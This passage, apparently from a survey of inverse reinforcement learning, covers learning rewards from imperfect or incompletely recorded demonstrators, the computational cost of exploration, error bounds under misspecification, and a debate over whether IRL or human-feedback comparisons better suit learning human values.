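A learner may not need to know why people make mistakes if it knows roughly how much the mistakes reduce performance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best possible performance. The learner keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within their limit. For example, if a trainee driver loses at most five minutes a trip, the learner can discard any reward under which the trainee's route would count as twenty minutes worse than the best one.

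Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close this set gets to the one an optimal demonstrator would have left. The first applies when a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. If the mixture spends 5% of its time on the wrong state-action pairs and the average declared shortfall is 0.02, the best policy falls short by at most 0.12 under any remaining reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that, under every badly wrong reward, at least one of them would exceed their declared shortfall, but none of them has to be nearly optimal.

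They also constructed cases in which their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while the error of a maximum-entropy method and of a method based on ranking the demonstrators stays constant. Methods that maximise likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

The declared limits are the weak point. If the trainee actually loses ten minutes, a limit of five can exclude the true reward, and more demonstrations will not restore it. A limit of an hour excludes very little. Behaviour does not reveal the right limit, because the size of a mistake depends on the unknown reward. The limits are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, although a driving instructor may find them much easier to supply than a full theory of human error.

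Sometimes the problem is that the records omit information the experts used. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data set omits blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the estimated advantage of B is log 3, or about 1.10. A larger data set would give the same estimate with more confidence.

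Benac and colleagues measure how much hidden information it would take to make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. They first fit a single reward to all patients. Then they freeze it and add a separate adjustment for each patient's record, keeping the total size of the adjustments as small as possible. In synthetic navigation tasks, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information. The method does not recover the missing facts. It also assumes that the doctors are good, and someone who trusts the records more than the doctors would read the same data as evidence of poor prescribing.

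### The cost of computing and exploring

Inferring a reward also takes a lot of trial and error. A typical algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward and finding the best policy for it, so it has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree of choices in which only one endpoint carries a reward to illustrate how much searching IRL can require. With four actions available at each of 15 steps, there are about a billion endpoints, and a learner that ignores the demonstrations while searching may have to try most of them. With ten actions at each step, there are a million billion. A large action set can therefore make IRL impractical even when the demonstrations are sufficient.

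The demonstrations can also guide the search. Swamy and others proposed in 2023 that the learner practise from states the demonstrator reached. If it starts at the last junction of the demonstrated trip and works backwards, it needs four attempts per junction, or 60 in all. This requires placing the learner in any of these states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot. Ren and colleagues avoid this requirement by mixing the demonstrator's data with the learner's own whenever they train the policy. The learner then only has to match the demonstrator under each reward, not find the best policy. In simulated control tasks, both versions of their method needed significantly less practice than standard IRL and consistently outperformed the 2023 method. However, their theoretical guarantees are weaker.

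These shortcuts are less safe when the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does. A humanoid robot that practises from just below a basketball hoop may learn to dunk, but this is useless if it can't jump that high. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study such cases, in which no policy available to the learner reproduces the demonstrator. They show that the number of demonstrations need not be the problem. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and has a finite set of policies Π, a tournament between the policies finds one whose loss is at most a fixed multiple of the unavoidable mismatch plus a term of order

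√( log(|Π|/δ) / N ) / (1 − γ)

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs. For a million policies, log|Π| is only about 14. But the tournament compares every pair of policies, which makes about 500 billion comparisons, and with neural networks it is out of the question.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a good policy in every case without further assumptions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues base this on a 2024 result by Jia and others, which covers problems with two actions and H decisions. With 30 decisions, any algorithm needs on the order of a billion queries to get within a quarter of the best value on some problems. This holds even if it can query a simulator that reveals the true rewards, or an expert who states the long-run value of any action. An IRL learner has neither the true rewards nor such an expert. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm's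 errors compound, because an early mistake leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes, so the total loss can grow with H² instead of H.

The condition that rescues efficient IRL concerns how flexible the learner's policies are. Take the states the demonstrator visits and any reward in the class. Compare the largest improvement from choosing the best action in each state with the largest improvement that one of the learner's policies can achieve. The completeness error c is the biggest difference between the two, over all rewards and all current policies. The learner does not have to copy the demonstrator's actions, as long as it has other ways to do nearly as well. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the loss is then at most

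Hc + H²e + H√(log|ℛ|/k)

where e is the error of the policy search, ℛ is the class of rewards and k is the number of times the algorithm updates the reward. For H = 100, c = 0.05, e = 0.0001, a million rewards and 10,000 updates, the three terms come to 5, 1 and 3.7, out of a possible 100. More computing reduces the second and third terms, and the 5 remains. The number of demonstrations does not appear because the theorem assumes that it is unlimited.

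When the learner cannot follow the demonstrator, practising from other starting points can help. Recordings of a mediocre robot of the same make may provide better starting points than recordings of a human expert, because they contain states the learner can reach. Experiments by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues on simulated movement tasks support this. The extra recordings do not need to be good demonstrations, so they are often easy to obtain.

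### The dispute over human values

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have considered IRL as a way to learn human values. *Data for IRL*, a post from a summer programme of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, discusses what data this would take and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. Most of its answers concern the kind of data needed. A short excerpt from a long plan may not reveal the goal; in the post's example, the goal could be in any of six states. Data about one topic may not reveal values that matter in another. For example, a debate on nuclear disarmament would not show how people weigh freedom against safety in a pandemic. Values also change, and few people today would want a machine with the values of 1522. However, because people share many values, a learner can use other people's behaviour to make up for a lack of data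 about one person.

The post also covers people who misunderstand their situation. For example, someone who doesn't know about a shortcut takes the longer route, and the learner infers that they like something along it. A commenter, Erik, replied that this problem and people's poor planning were the central obstacles, while others on the list seemed solvable with reasonable effort. He doubted that IRL would solve alignment and expected asking people to compare options to work better. The post's author agreed that these two obstacles were probably the hardest.

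Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on asking for comparisons. People judge a system's outputs, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is trained to score well by that model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended this work and wrote that much of the earlier alignment research is necessary only if RLHF is "prohibitively sample-inefficient". When a reader asked for examples, a reply in the discussion named IRL. According to the reply, IRL mostly learns from indirect evidence about what people value, and its inferences are predictably worse than those from RLHF. Its main advantage in many cases is that it needs less data, though the reply allowed that some IRL research might overcome real limitations of RLHF.

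On this view, the shortage of data is a reason to use IRL only as long as direct feedback takes too much effort to collect. An early RLHF system taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 bits of human feedback, which suggests that collecting feedback need not take that much effort. Comparisons can also cover options that people never choose.

But the people who make the comparisons have biases too, and a learner still needs a model of how their judgements relate to what they want. Christiano himself lists the difficulty of evaluating consequences among the main problems with RLHF. Whether comparisons give better evidence than demonstrations therefore depends on whether judging is easier than doing. Judging is easier for a backflip, which most people can recognise but few can perform. For a plan whose effects will take twenty years to appear, a person may be as likely to make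 a mistake in judging it as in choosing it.

### Telling the obstacles apart

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide a learner's error into three parts: one from having few demonstrations, one from imperfect search, and one from misspecification, which neither more data nor more computing can reduce. This suggests a simple test. Train the learner on more and more demonstrations, keep everything else fixed, and watch the error. In this invented example, the part due to limited data halves whenever the number of demonstrations quadruples:

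| Demonstrations | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error if only data is short | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Error with a further 0.15 from other causes | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.175 |

More demonstrations are worth collecting in the first row's case, but soon stop being worth collecting in the second. The next step in the second case is to keep the demonstrations fixed and increase the amount of practice or computing. If the error falls, the search was the problem. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in the features, the learner's policies, the records or the assumed model of behaviour.

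Published results differ on whether a shortage of data is the main obstacle. More demonstrations raised the win rate of Wiliński and colleagues' fine-tuned models, so a lack of data had been holding them back. In Google's nine test cities, a richer reward function matched more routes than a linear one on the same trips, so the limit there was the class of reward functions. For Chiang and colleagues' simulated robots, one demonstration was already enough.

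The test depends on which error one measures. All five accounts of the commuter in the traffic jam predict the same behaviour, so the error in predicted actions can fall to zero even when the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one. Measuring the error in a new town would expose a missing feature such as scenery, but a wrong pair of planner and reward can predict correctly there too. The observer could ask the commuter whether they enjoy the jam, but the answer is also behaviour, and it shows which account is right only if the observer assumes that the commuter is honest and knows what they want.
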